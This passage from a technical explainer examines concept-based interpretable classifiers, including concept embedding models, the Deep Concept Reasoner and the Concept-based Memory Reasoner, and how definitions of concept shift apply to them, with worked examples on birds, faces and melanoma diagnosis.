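| AwA2, 10% of concepts | 89.33 | 76.28 | 89.39 | 90.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.79 | 76.97 | 79.12 | 80.05 |
| CelebA | 25.39 | 24.18 | 35.43 | 34.89 |

When three quarters of the CUB concepts were removed, the soft bottleneck lost 14.5 points and the concept embedding model lost only 2.3. Better concept recognition does not explain the difference, because the two models recognized the concepts about equally well. The average ROC AUC for the concepts was 88.2% for the soft bottleneck and 89.4% for the embedding model on the reduced task, and 89.8% and 89.6% on the full task.

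The embedding model also beat the black box on every dataset except CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for which the team generated the concept labels automatically. It probably did better partly because concept labels provide extra training information, as they seem to have done in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments. On CelebA, the concepts are six of the eight attributes that define the class, so their labels give the model most of the information that determines the class during training.

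A controlled test by Skirzyński and colleagues isolates the effect of missing concepts more cleanly. Their models sorted images of fictional robots into two types according to body parts. With all the relevant concepts, an ordinary bottleneck model scored 84.5% and a concept embedding model 84.2%. The team then replaced the concept for pointy or flat feet with six specific foot shapes, but 40% of the test robots had none of these shapes. The bottleneck model fell to 77.6%, while the embedding model scored 85.8%. Even with every concept corrected, none of the concept-based models beat the black box, which scored 88%. The team concludes that no architecture can make up for a missing concept. The embeddings did contain the missing foot shape, since a probe trained on robots with the unfamiliar feet recovered it with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on robots with familiar feet were only 30%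 to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, so a label predictor trained on familiar feet could make little use of this information.

### The Concept Alignment Score

Accuracy does not show whether the vector for "white wings" has much to do with white wings. To measure this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the Concept Alignment Score (CAS). For one concept, it takes the embeddings of all test images and groups similar ones into clusters. It then checks whether the images within each cluster have the same label for the concept, using a measure called homogeneity:

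homogeneity = 1 − H(C | cluster) / H(C).

H(C) is the entropy of the concept labels, which is 1 bit if half of the images have the concept and 0 if all or none do. H(C | cluster) is the average entropy remaining within the clusters. Suppose five of ten birds have white wings, and the embeddings form two clusters of five. If one cluster contains all the white-winged birds, homogeneity is 1. If one has four white-winged birds and the other has one, the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits and homogeneity is 0.28. The CAS averages homogeneity over all concepts and over many numbers of clusters, from two up to the number of test images.

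On Dot, concept embedding models scored 96%, hybrids 73% and soft bottlenecks 88%. On CUB, they scored 86%, 83% and 81% respectively. A high score means that images with similar embeddings tend to agree on the concept, but it is weak evidence that the embedding represents the concept and little else. The black box, trained without concept labels, scored 82% on CUB, slightly more than the soft bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that many bird concepts occur only in particular species, so a network that groups birds by species will also group them by concept. The averaging also raises scores, because when there are as many clusters as images, each cluster contains one image and is therefore homogeneous whatever the embeddings are.

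The score also does not penalize an embedding for containing information beyond its concept. When the researchers plotted the embeddings for "white wings", birds with and without white wings formed two separate groups, but within each group birds of the same species lay close together, so the embeddings also contained information about species. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) therefore reports the CAS alongside a separate score for leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) suggests that the vectors c⁺ and c⁻ may encode only weakly whether the concept is present.

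To test whether the embeddings capture concepts that the model never learned, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on 28 of the CUB concepts and then fitted linear probes to predict the other 84 from the bottleneck. The probes were right 94.33% of the time with concept embeddings and 91.83% with the hybrid, which the researchers took as a sign that the embeddings are more interpretable. But guessing "absent" is usually right for these concepts, and because all birds of a species share the same labels, a bottleneck that identifies the species contains most of what the probes need. The result shows that the embeddings hold useful information about birds, but not that a person can interpret them.

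Barbiero and colleagues object that people cannot interpret concept embeddings. An embedding for "yellow" might begin 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, and none of these numbers has a meaning of its own. A person can still check the truth degree of "yellow", but the label predictor uses the embedding. Even if the predictor is linear, its weight on the third number does not show how yellowness affects the prediction. A decision tree trained on embeddings has the same problem because it splits on these numbers.

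## The Deep Concept Reasoner: rules written from embeddings and evaluated on truth degrees

The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) is a label predictor that uses concept embeddings to write a logic rule for each input, then applies the rule to the truth degrees to get the answer. Barbiero and colleagues designed it to combine the accuracy of embeddings with a prediction that people can read. For a photograph of a banana, the rule might be

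banana ⇔ ¬round ∧ yellow,

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Every term is a named concept, so a person can check the rule against the photograph. "Soft" does not appear because bananas can be soft or firm. DCR needs an embedding and a truth degree for each concept, and in most of the experiments a previously trained concept embedding model supplied both.

### Writing the rule

For each class, DCR has two small neural networks that process the concepts one at a time. The role network φ takes a concept's embedding and outputs a number between 0 and 1. An output near 1 means the concept is used as it is ("yellow"), and an output near 0 means it is negated ("not round"). The relevance network ψ takes the same embedding and outputs a number near 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and near 0 if not.

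### Computing the answer

Since all these values can lie between 0 and 1, DCR uses fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" to partial truth. Barbiero and colleagues chose the Gödel version, in which "not x" is 1 − x, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. The model first combines each concept's role φ with its truth degree c:

ℓ = min{max(1 − φ, c), max(1 − c, φ)}.

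ℓ equals c when the concept's role is 1 and 1 − c when its role is 0. The model then computes max(1 − ψ, ℓ) for each concept and outputs the smallest of these values. An irrelevant concept has ψ = 0, so its value is 1 and it cannot lower the output.

| Concept | Truth degree c | Role φ | Relevance ψ | ℓ | max(1 − ψ, ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Round | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
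| Yellow | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Here the model gives "banana" a value of 0.8. If the truth degree of "round" were 0.9 and the rule stayed the same, the answer would drop to 0.1. Under product logic, another common version, "and" multiplies the values, so the original values would give 0.57, and each additional term with a value below 1 would lower the answer further.

### Keeping the rule short

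People find short rules easier to read, so the relevance network makes the concepts compete. It gives each concept i a score sᵢ and computes

γᵢ = ln(e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))  and  ψᵢ = σ(γᵢ − τ·γ̄),

where γ̄ is the average of γ over all concepts and τ is a setting that the user chooses. With τ = 1, the formula simplifies to σ(sᵢ − s̄), so a concept counts as relevant if it scores above the average. Scores of 0 for "soft" and 3 for both "round" and "yellow" give relevances of 0.12, 0.73 and 0.73.

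A larger τ gives longer rules. Barbiero and colleagues report using τ = 100 on XOR, Trigonometry, Dot, CelebA and Mutagenicity (a set of molecules). In the example above, this would raise all three relevances to almost 1, and the same happens for any scores when there are at most a few dozen concepts. As expected, the rules they report for XOR and Trigonometry contain every concept, including Trigonometry's third, which has no influence on the label. But the rules contain on average only 1 of 3 concepts for CelebA and 13.6 of 30 for Mutagenicity, so the published formula may not fully describe how the team extracted them.

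### Accepting any number of concepts

DCR applies the same two networks to every concept and takes the minimum of the values they produce, so it can process any number of concepts without retraining. A logistic regression trained on three concepts would need retraining to use a fourth, because it has no weight for it. Barbiero and colleagues relied on DCR's ability to handle a varying number of concepts in the CelebA test with changed concepts.

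The networks identify a concept only by its embedding. The role network can negate "round" but not "yellow" only if their embeddings differ in a way it has learned to distinguish. DCR will produce a rule for a new concept whose embedding is unlike any in the training data, but the rule may not make sense. Adding a concept also shifts the average score, which can change the relevance of the other concepts.

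### Results with unchanged concepts

Barbiero and colleagues trained decision trees, logistic regression and XGBoost on truth degrees and, separately, on embeddings. DCR outperformed the interpretable baselines most, by up to about 25% in ROC AUC, on Dot and in the CelebA test with changed concepts. In most cases, trees and logistic regression also improved when given embeddings, so much of DCR's advantage seems to come from the information in the embeddings rather than the use of logic. The team notes that logistic regression may be enough for simpler tasks.

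In MNIST-Addition, the model receives pictures of two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The training data give only the sums, so the model must learn to recognize the digits without digit labels. DCR reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules of addition. To reach this accuracy, the researchers made the encoder assign one digit to each picture and added a second predictor that used only the truth degrees. From 10,000 training examples, they extracted correct rules for all 100 pairs of digits, along with one wrong rule (3 + 6 = 8) that occurred once.

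When the input changed too little to alter the prediction, DCR's rules did not change measurably on XOR, Trigonometry or Mutagenicity. On Dot, the score for change was 0.165, where 0 is best. This was better than the 0.592 of LIME, which explains a black box by fitting a simple model around one prediction, but slightly worse than the 0.148 of a neural network that also produces rules. Trees and logistic regression score 0 automatically because they use the same rules for every input.

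A good explanation should also show which concepts to change to alter the prediction. The team flipped concepts one by one, starting with the most relevant, and measured how much of the model's confidence remained. Lower values mean that confidence fell faster.

| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | XGBoost | XGBoost with LIME | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.339 | 0.992 | 0.680 | 0.674 | 0.344 |
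| Trigonometry | 0.395 | 0.451 | 0.739 | 0.424 | 0.255 |
| Dot | 0.443 | 0.530 | 0.804 | 0.450 | 0.394 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.924 | 0.249 | 0.705 |

DCR did well on the three artificial datasets, although the uncertainty is large (±0.5 on XOR, for example). It did much worse than a decision tree on Mutagenicity, where the task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. The team attributes this to DCR's rules spreading relevance over more concepts, about 14 per rule against 5 for the tree. This explanation is incomplete, because one false term should make an "and" rule false no matter how many other terms it has.

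### Deciding the answer while writing the rule

Barbiero and colleagues write that DCR provides "a totally interpretable decision". This is doubtful because the networks choose the roles separately for each input. Take a ripe plum, which is soft and round but not yellow. If the networks write

banana ⇔ soft ∧ round ∧ ¬yellow,

every role matches its truth degree, the rule is true, and the model predicts "banana". Reversing any one of the roles makes the rule false. Declaring every concept irrelevant leaves an empty rule, which is always true. The networks can therefore produce either answer for any input, whatever its concepts are. The evaluation of the rule is transparent, but the decision may already have happened inside two networks that nobody can read.

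To exceed the 75% limit on Dot, DCR must write different rules for examples with the same concept values, and neither rule includes the reason for the difference. The team's error analysis has a similar problem. They attribute the four mistakes they list on Trigonometry to wrongly predicted concepts, but in all four the first two concepts are "absent" and "present", a combination that does not determine the label.

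The recovered rules are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that predicted the answer first and then copied the concept values into a rule would recover the same rules. For an XOR example with only the second concept present, the correct rule is "the second and not the first", which is also the only rule that contains both concepts and is true for that example.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) treats DCR's rule itself as a side channel. Marra also co-authored the DCR paper. Debot and Marra distinguish functional interpretability, where a person can follow the final calculation, from representation interpretability, where the prediction depends only on quantities a person can understand. DCR has functional interpretability, but has the second kind only to the extent that its predictions do not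 depend on the choice of rule. Their Sidechannel Independence Score measures this as the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input.

Models trained only for accuracy, including DCR, had low scores. When Debot and Marra added a penalty for relying on the side channel in MNIST-Addition, DCR was either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. The test is strict because a sum of 17 can come from 8 + 9 or 9 + 8, and no single "and" rule covers both. A low score therefore shows that DCR's answers depended on which rule the networks wrote, but not necessarily that DCR used information beyond the concepts.

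In another test, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, gave DCR only the concept values, without embeddings. On CUB with per-image labels and predicted concepts, its F1 score, averaged over the species, was 25.4%, compared with 43.6% for logistic regression. On SUN, which has 717 classes, DCR scored 0.01% and logistic regression 10.9%. DCR was built for embeddings, so these scores don't show how well it normally performs, but they suggest that the rules alone contribute little accuracy.

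Barbiero and colleagues defend the design by arguing that the embeddings only help to build the rule, while every term in the executed rule has a clear meaning. They acknowledge that each rule applies to a single input. To describe the whole model, they round the rules for the training examples to plain yes/no terms and join them with "or", but caution that the result may not match the model's exact reasoning. They add that rules can become long when many concepts are needed to tell two classes apart.

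### A fixed rulebook: the Concept-based Memory Reasoner

Because DCR writes its rules one input at a time, nobody can inspect them all before using the model. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) instead learns a fixed set of rules for each class. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, a team that included four of DCR's authors, introduced it for this reason. In each rule, every concept is positive, negative or irrelevant. For each input x, a neural network called the selector assigns a probability to every rule s, and the model computes

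P(y = 1 | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · Πᵢ tₛᵢ,

where tₛᵢ is the truth degree cᵢ if concept i is positive in rule s, 1 − cᵢ if it is negative, and 1 if it is irrelevant.

Suppose the banana rulebook contains "yellow and not round" and "soft and yellow", and the truth degrees are 0.8 for "yellow", 0.2 for "round" and 0.5 for "soft". The first rule gives 0.8 · (1 − 0.2) = 0.64 and the second gives 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.40. If the selector assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the answer is 0.9 · 0.64 + 0.1 · 0.40 ≈ 0.62. During training, an extra term pushes each rule toward the concept values of the positive examples that use it, so that the rules describe typical members of the class.

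A fixed rulebook lets people check the model in advance. On CelebA with 12 concepts, Debot and colleagues verified that the model would never predict wavy hair for someone it had classified as bald, because every wavy-hair rule that could be true contained "not bald". People can also add rules. When the team allowed too few rules for MNIST-Addition, the model learned some that were too general. After the team added correct rules and continued training, the model's own rules also became correct.

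The team compared CMR with several other models, including DCR, and rounded all truth degrees to 0 or 1 to limit leakage. The figures are accuracy in percent, except those for CUB, which are ROC AUC on ten species.

| | Linear | Decision tree | DCR | CMR | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Addition | 0.00 | 96.73 | 90.70 | 97.25 | 83.26 |
| Same, without concepts for 0 and 1 | 0.00 | 77.63 | 92.24 | 94.65 | 83.26 |
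| CelebA | 49.02 | 49.60 | 35.65 | 63.17 | 65.33 |
| CUB | 50.60 | 51.83 | 50.00 | 60.07 | 64.07 |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 45.15 | 83.15 | 67.30 | 85.14 | 88.67 |

DCR did worse than a decision tree on four of the five tasks, even though the concept set did not change between training and testing. These tests used product logic and τ = 10, so they do not repeat the 2023 experiments, but they show that DCR's advantage over trees depends on the task and the settings. DCR clearly beat the tree only when the concepts for two digits were missing and the choice of rule could make up for their absence.

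CMR has a similar weakness. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for the selector to produce any answer regardless of the concepts: an empty rule, a rule that requires every concept and a rule that requires their absence. The selector can choose the empty rule for "yes" and whichever of the others is false for "no". CMR learned similar rules in practice. With a single concept on CelebA, it learned the empty rule and two rules that together always allowed it to answer "no". On the restaurant reviews, it learned empty rules for both "positive" and "negative", along with rules that required the food to be good and bad at once. A person can spot such rules in advance, but cannot see why the selector uses one for a particular input.

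The selector also accounts for some of the accuracy. In another test on the reviews, the team gave CMR the rules from a decision tree and didn't let it learn any others. CMR was still more accurate than the tree, and since both used the same rules, the improvement must have come from the selector.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later models keep the rules or formulas fixed but change their form or reduce the selector's influence. Debot and Marra supplied CMR with rules from a decision tree, let it learn three more, and penalized reliance on the selector. Without the selector, this version predicts "yes" if any of its rules is true. On MNIST-Addition, it was almost perfectly accurate and almost completely independent of the selector, which the original CMR had not achieved. This worked because the digits fully determine the sum, so the same result cannot be expected on CelebA, where the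 concepts are incomplete.

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the approach by using rules to predict some concepts from others, as well as to predict the label. With two or more rules for each concept and label, this model can represent anything an ordinary neural network classifier can, whatever the concepts are. As with CMR, high accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts determine the answer.

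Long "and" rules also become unreliable when there are many concepts. If a rule uses 112 concepts and the encoder gets each of them right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are right only about 3% of the time. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, found that the error rates of DCR and CMR came close to 100% on CUB and CIFAR-10, where they used more than 100 concepts. They replaced the rules with a small set of formulas, such as weighted sums, and a selector chooses among them for each input. One wrong concept shifts a weighted sum without necessarily reversing the result. These models stayed accurate with many concepts, and a person can read all the formulas in advance, but De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is still a black box.

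Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's model, FLARE, has no selector. It learns rules with up to three conditions. Each rule adds points for or against a class in proportion to how true it is, and the class with the most points wins. The rules and their point values are the same for every input. On CUB with predicted concepts, FLARE scored 43.9%, about the same as logistic regression and well above DCR's 25.4%. The team did not test whether people understand the rules.

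*CLMN* (Yang, 2025) adapts DCR's role and relevance networks to text. Unlike DCR, it makes the final prediction with a linear layer over the text features and concept embeddings. The rule serves only as an explanation, so it may not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

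## What "concept shift" means

In Barbiero and colleagues' CelebA test, "concept shift" means that the list of named concepts changes between training and testing. Most research on shifting data uses the phrase differently, with "concept" meaning the category that a model learns to recognize. In this older sense, the concept for a melanoma classifier is melanoma itself, while the concepts in a concept-based model are signs such as dots and streaks.

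### How the term developed

*Beyond Incremental Processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) presented a program that learned a concept as a combination of "and", "or" and "not" conditions. When a prediction failed, the program had to determine whether the cause was noise or the concept had begun to drift.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) explains that researchers first defined a concept as a set of objects, or as a function from an object's attributes to its class. Such a function must put objects with identical attributes in the same class, but two lesions with the same signs can have different diagnoses. Later work on data streams therefore defined the concept as the joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and label. Any change in this distribution then counts as concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020)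 and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) both use this broad definition. The 2026 paper calls a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(y|X) "real drift".

Concept shift now usually means a change in P(y|x), as in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) complained that inconsistent names made the literature hard to search. It proposed "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution, "covariate shift" for a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same, and "concept shift" for a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same.

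Usage is still inconsistent, even within single works. The abstract of Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues' survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) links concept shift to new classes, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs, but their formal definition covers any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) changes. They add that computer vision researchers often treat changes of concept and changes in semantics as interchangeable.

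### Four kinds of shift

Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma from two signs, dots and streaks, and a new clinic starts to use it. Let x be the photograph, c the signs that are really present and y the diagnosis. The subscripts "tr" and "te" stand for training and test. Four different things can change:

| Shift | Example at the new clinic | What fails | Would a perfect concept encoder help? |
|---|---|---|---|
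| Concept-set shift | It records "blue haze" instead of "streaks" | Label predictor | No |
| Concept-label shift | Streaks indicate melanoma less often | Label predictor | No |
| Combination shift | Dots and streaks occur together for the first time | Label predictor, sometimes the encoder | Partly |
| Appearance shift | A new camera blurs the streaks | Encoder | Usually |

Combination shift and appearance shift are both forms of input shift.

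Concept-set shift means that the list of available concepts, S, differs between training and test (S_tr ≠ S_te). The patients, photographs and diagnoses can all stay the same, so no probability has to change. The standard definitions do not cover this case because they compare distributions over the same variables. Suppose a logistic regression is trained on dots and streaks, but at test time blue haze is available instead of streaks. The model gets no value for streaks and has no weight for blue haze, so even a perfect reading of blue haze would not help until someone retrained it.

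### When the signs predict the diagnosis differently

Concept-label shift means that the probability of a label given the concepts differs between training and test data (P_te(y|c) ≠ P_tr(y|c)). Better concept predictions cannot fix this, because the label predictor would still apply an outdated relation to them. Only the label predictor needs updating. *Tree of Concepts* (2026) separates the concept predictor from the label predictor for this reason, so that the label predictor can follow changing clinical correlations while the concepts keep their meaning.

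This kind of shift can be impossible to detect without new diagnoses. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test on unlabeled images can distinguish two situations with identical distributions of images but different labeling rules. If both situations are equally likely beforehand, any such test is wrong at least half the time. The concept predictions come from the same images, so they cannot reveal the change either.

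Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish problems in which the inputs cause the label from problems in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. When the label causes the inputs, they define concept shift as a change in P(x|y) while P(y) stays the same. If the disease becomes rarer but P(x|y) stays the same, they call the change prior probability shift.

Suppose that streaks appear in 60% of melanomas and 10% of harmless lesions. At a specialist clinic where 10% of lesions are melanomas, the probability of melanoma given streaks is

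0.10·0.60 / (0.10·0.60 + 0.90·0.10) = 40%.

At a screening center where only 1% are melanomas, the same calculation gives 6%. P(y|c) has changed a lot, although melanomas look the same as before. This is concept-label shift as defined here, but not concept shift according to Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Webb and colleagues also count any change in P(Y|X) as "class drift" and consider the extra conditions unnecessary.

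When only the frequency of the disease changes, the log-odds of melanoma shift by the same amount for every combination of signs. In this example, a logistic regression that was accurate at the specialist clinic only needs its constant lowered by ln 11, or about 2.4. Its weights remain correct, and the problem would not be detectable from its ROC AUC. If melanomas began to look different, the weights would have to change as well.

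P(y|c) can also change while P(y|x) stays the same, if the concepts are incomplete. Suppose that 60% of large lesions with streaks are melanomas but only 20% of small ones, and that the photographs show size but the concepts don't include it. If half of the training lesions with streaks are large, 40% of the training lesions with streaks are melanomas. At a clinic where 90% are large, 0.9·60% + 0.1·20% = 56% are melanomas. Each photograph still has the same probability of showing a melanoma, so a model that also used size would not need a new rule. The label predictor of a concept bottleneck model is out of date, even though there is no concept shift by the usual definition.

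### When the inputs change

Combination shift means that P_te(c) ≠ P_tr(c) while P(y|c) stays the same. If the label predictor has learned P(y|c) correctly, its probabilities remain correct, but its accuracy can still change. At the specialist clinic, 15% of lesions have streaks. Lesions with streaks are still more likely to be harmless than not, so the best guess from streaks alone is always "harmless", which is right 90% of the time. If half of the lesions had streaks, that guess would be right only 78% of the time because of the harder mix of patients, not a fault in the model.

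A combination that never occurred in training is a bigger problem. Suppose no training lesion had both dots and streaks. For a lesion with both, a logistic regression adds the two weights. A decision tree that splits on streaks first ignores the dots, because no training lesion in the streaks branch had any. Either prediction could be wrong, and there is no way to tell which from the training data.

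Concept-label shift is also undefined for a combination of concepts with zero probability in training, because P_tr(y|c) has no determinate value there. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measures of concept shift can then take arbitrary values. Their alternative measure pairs test inputs mostly with nearby training inputs and compares their label distributions. It could, for example, compare lesions with the new combination of signs to lesions that have only one of the signs. The result is well defined, but it depends on how the researcher measures distance between inputs.

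New combinations can also cause errors in the encoder. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a model trained on yellow apples and green bananas should recognize a green apple. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that vision models that were almost perfect on familiar combinations lost 60–80% of their accuracy on new ones, even with four times as much training data. Training on a greater variety of combinations helped more. A perfect encoder would remove this source of error, but the label predictor would still have to extrapolate from familiar combinations to label the new one.

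Appearance shift means that P_te(x|c) ≠ P_tr(x|c), so lesions with the same signs look different in the training and test photographs. The meaning of the signs stays the same. Schmalwasser and colleagues state this assumption in their analysis of borrowed concept images, saying that the inputs may change but the probability of a concept given an input stays the same. In standard terms, both appearance shift and combination shift are covariate shift if P(y|x) also stays the same.

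Appearance shift can look like concept-label shift to someone who has only the model's concept predictions. Suppose the new camera makes the encoder miss half of all streaks at the specialist clinic. Among lesions that the encoder labels "no streaks", the share of melanomas rises from about 5% to 8%, although the true relation between streaks and melanoma has not changed. Checking some of the encoder's labels by hand would show that it is missing streaks.

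A perfect encoder solves the problem only if the label predictor works well when given correct concepts. The label predictor in Koh and colleagues' x-ray model with a low concept weight did not. In a concept embedding model, correct truth degrees are not enough, because the label predictor also uses vectors computed from the altered photograph.

### Choi and colleagues' definitions

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, offer a classification designed for concept bottleneck models built on large pretrained networks. They distinguish two shifts by what happens to the distributions of scores and predictions:

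- Low-level shift: P_te(scores) = P_tr(scores), and therefore P_te(predictions) = P_tr(predictions). Examples are noise, blur and pixelation.
- Concept-level shift: P_te(scores) ≠ P_tr(scores), but P_te(predictions) = P_tr(predictions). An example is a photograph in which land replaces a water background.

These equations describe how a robust model should behave. Under a literal reading of the definition, blur that changes the concept scores is not a low-level shift, but Choi and colleagues treat the change in scores as a failure under low-level shift.

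They identify three ways a model can fail. In one, its concept scores are unstable under a low-level shift, which corresponds to an encoder failing under appearance shift. In another, its label predictor is unstable under a concept-level shift, which mostly corresponds to combination shift. For example, if more patients at a skin clinic have body hair around the lesion, a concept for hair should be present more often, but the diagnoses should not change.

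Finally, the concept set may be incomplete, so that no label predictor could work in both settings. Incompleteness is a property of the concepts rather than a kind of shift. In the example above, lesion size is a missing concept, and its absence became a problem only when the mix of lesions changed. Adding size would supply the missing information but would also create a concept-set shift for the existing label predictor.

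The definitions have a weakness, since two distributions can match even when the individual predictions are wrong. For example, a model that calls every lesion harmless has the same distribution of predictions in every setting. Such a constant predictor always exists, so every concept set would be complete under the formal definition. Choi and colleagues evidently intend something stronger, as they add that completeness implies a mapping from concept scores to labels that covers both settings.

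Their scheme also leaves out two of the four shifts. It excludes concept-set shift because the list of concepts is fixed, and it does not cover a change in the diagnostic criteria because its test data are transformed images that keep their original labels.

### Hard cases

**A sign gets a new name.** *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives regional names such as "soda", "pop" and "coke" as an example of concept shift. But if a clinic starts to call streaks "radial lines", the lesions and the diagnosis stay the same. An encoder trained on labeled photographs works as before, and only software that matches concepts by name would treat this as a concept-set shift. In a model that gets its concepts from CLIP's text encoder, the new phrase would produce a different vector, which could change the concept scores.

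The reverse case, in which a concept keeps its name but changes meaning, is harder. Suppose the clinic decides to count only streaks at the edge of a lesion. The old encoder and label predictor still produce the same diagnoses. But a clinician who corrects "streaks" according to the new definition gives the label predictor a value it wasn't trained to use. For the same reason, an encoder that was perfect by the new definition could make the diagnoses worse. For the label predictor, the new definition amounts to a concept-label shift, even though the disease is the same.

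**Signs split or merge.** Lamaakal and colleagues include splits and merges among the changes that long-lived systems face, as when biologists divide one species into several. If "streaks" becomes "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks", the old value is easy to recover, because streaks are present if either new sign is. The old label predictor works as well as before but cannot use the finer distinction. A merge is worse, because nobody can recover the two original values from the combined sign. If irregular streaks indicate melanoma 60% of the time and regular ones 20%, and both are equally common, the combined sign supports only a single estimate of 40% for both.

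**A new sign correlates with an old one.** Suppose the clinic records "branched lines" instead of streaks, and 80% of lesions with branched lines also have streaks. The concept set has changed, but someone might enter the new sign in the model's input for the old one. If branched lines add no information about melanoma once streaks are known, about 0.8·40% + 0.2·5% = 33% of lesions with branched lines are melanomas, while the model still uses the 40% figure for streaks. The substitution has turned a concept-set shift into a fairly mild concept-label shift. With a weaker correlation, the error would be larger. The effect of replacing concepts with correlated ones, as in the CelebA test, therefore depends on how strong the correlations are and which new concept replaces which old one.

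## Why decision trees and logistic regression fail when the test concepts differ

Logistic regression and decision trees treat each concept as a separate input with a fixed role. If some training concepts are unavailable at test time and others replace them, the model lacks values it needs and has learned nothing about the new concepts. The CelebA test in the Deep Concept Reasoner paper deliberately creates this kind of shift in the concept set.

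### The CelebA test

Barbiero and colleagues wanted test concepts that were related to the training concepts without matching them exactly, as "beard" is related to "mustaches". They took the attributes from the 2022 CelebA task and made two partly overlapping sets. The label predictors trained on the three most frequent concepts, and at test time they received the third, fourth and fifth most frequent. Numbered by frequency, the concepts were:

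- Training: c₁, c₂, c₃
- Test: c₃, c₄, c₅

The paper does not name the five concepts. "Mustache" is probably not one of them, because the 2022 task uses the attributes most evenly split between present and absent, and most faces have no mustache.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had labelled each of the 256 combinations of eight attributes by reading it as a binary number, so a face with the digits 10110010 belongs to class 178. Each of the six concepts is therefore one binary digit of the label. Knowing any three of them narrows the 256 possible classes to 32, so the test concepts contain about as much information about the label as the training concepts do.

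Barbiero and colleagues write that they used the 2022 setting, but do not describe the label again. In an example in their appendix, a CelebA prediction changes from class 0 to class 4, so there were more than two classes.

Each concept had a truth degree and an embedding of 16 numbers. DCR needed no adjustment for the new list of concepts, but the other models need a fixed number of inputs, so the team filled the empty inputs with zeros (zero-padding). They chose the settings for the trees, logistic regression and XGBoost by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out a third of the training data. Careless tuning is therefore unlikely to have caused the failure, although tuning on the training data could not favor settings that cope well with new concepts.

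Barbiero and colleagues plotted the average ROC AUC of nine models over five training runs but did not give the numerical values. The models were DCR and two versions each of a decision tree, logistic regression, XGBoost and ReluNet (a neural network that also produces rules), one trained on truth degrees and one on embeddings. According to the paper, the interpretable models "behave almost randomly", while DCR "still generalizes well".

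DCR outperformed the interpretable baselines by up to about 25%. If the baselines scored close to 50% and the lead is in percentage points, DCR scored about 75% or less on CelebA. The text does not discuss XGBoost or the embedding-based models separately for this test.

### How logistic regression fails

A smaller example with a yes/no label shows what happens. Suppose that training on the first three concepts produced the formula

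z = −2 + 3c₁ + 2c₂ + c₃,

and that each of the five concepts has its own input column. During training, the columns for c₄ and c₅ contain only zeros, so their weights have no effect on any prediction. The settings that Barbiero and colleagues tried all penalize large weights, which makes zero the best weight for a column of zeros. The model therefore ignores c₄ and c₅ at test time, even though they now contain real values.

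The columns for c₁ and c₂ now contain only zeros, so the formula reduces to z = −2 + c₃. The score can only be −2 or −1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.27.

| True values of c₁, c₂, c₃ | Probability with all three | Probability with c₁ and c₂ set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

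Both probabilities are below 0.5, so the model predicts "no" for every face. It also gives a face with all three concepts the same score as a face with only the third.

The AUC can still be above 50%. Suppose c₃ is present in 60% of the positive examples and 40% of the negative ones. A positive example then scores higher than a negative one in 0.6 · 0.6 = 36% of random pairs, and the two tie in 48%. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 60%. An AUC near 50% would therefore mean that c₃ is almost useless on its own or that the model did not use it properly.

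### How a decision tree fails

A tree for the same problem might first split on c₁ and predict "yes" if c₁ is present. If c₁ is absent, the tree splits on c₂ and predicts "no" if c₂ is also absent. Only faces without c₁ but with c₂ reach a third split, on c₃.

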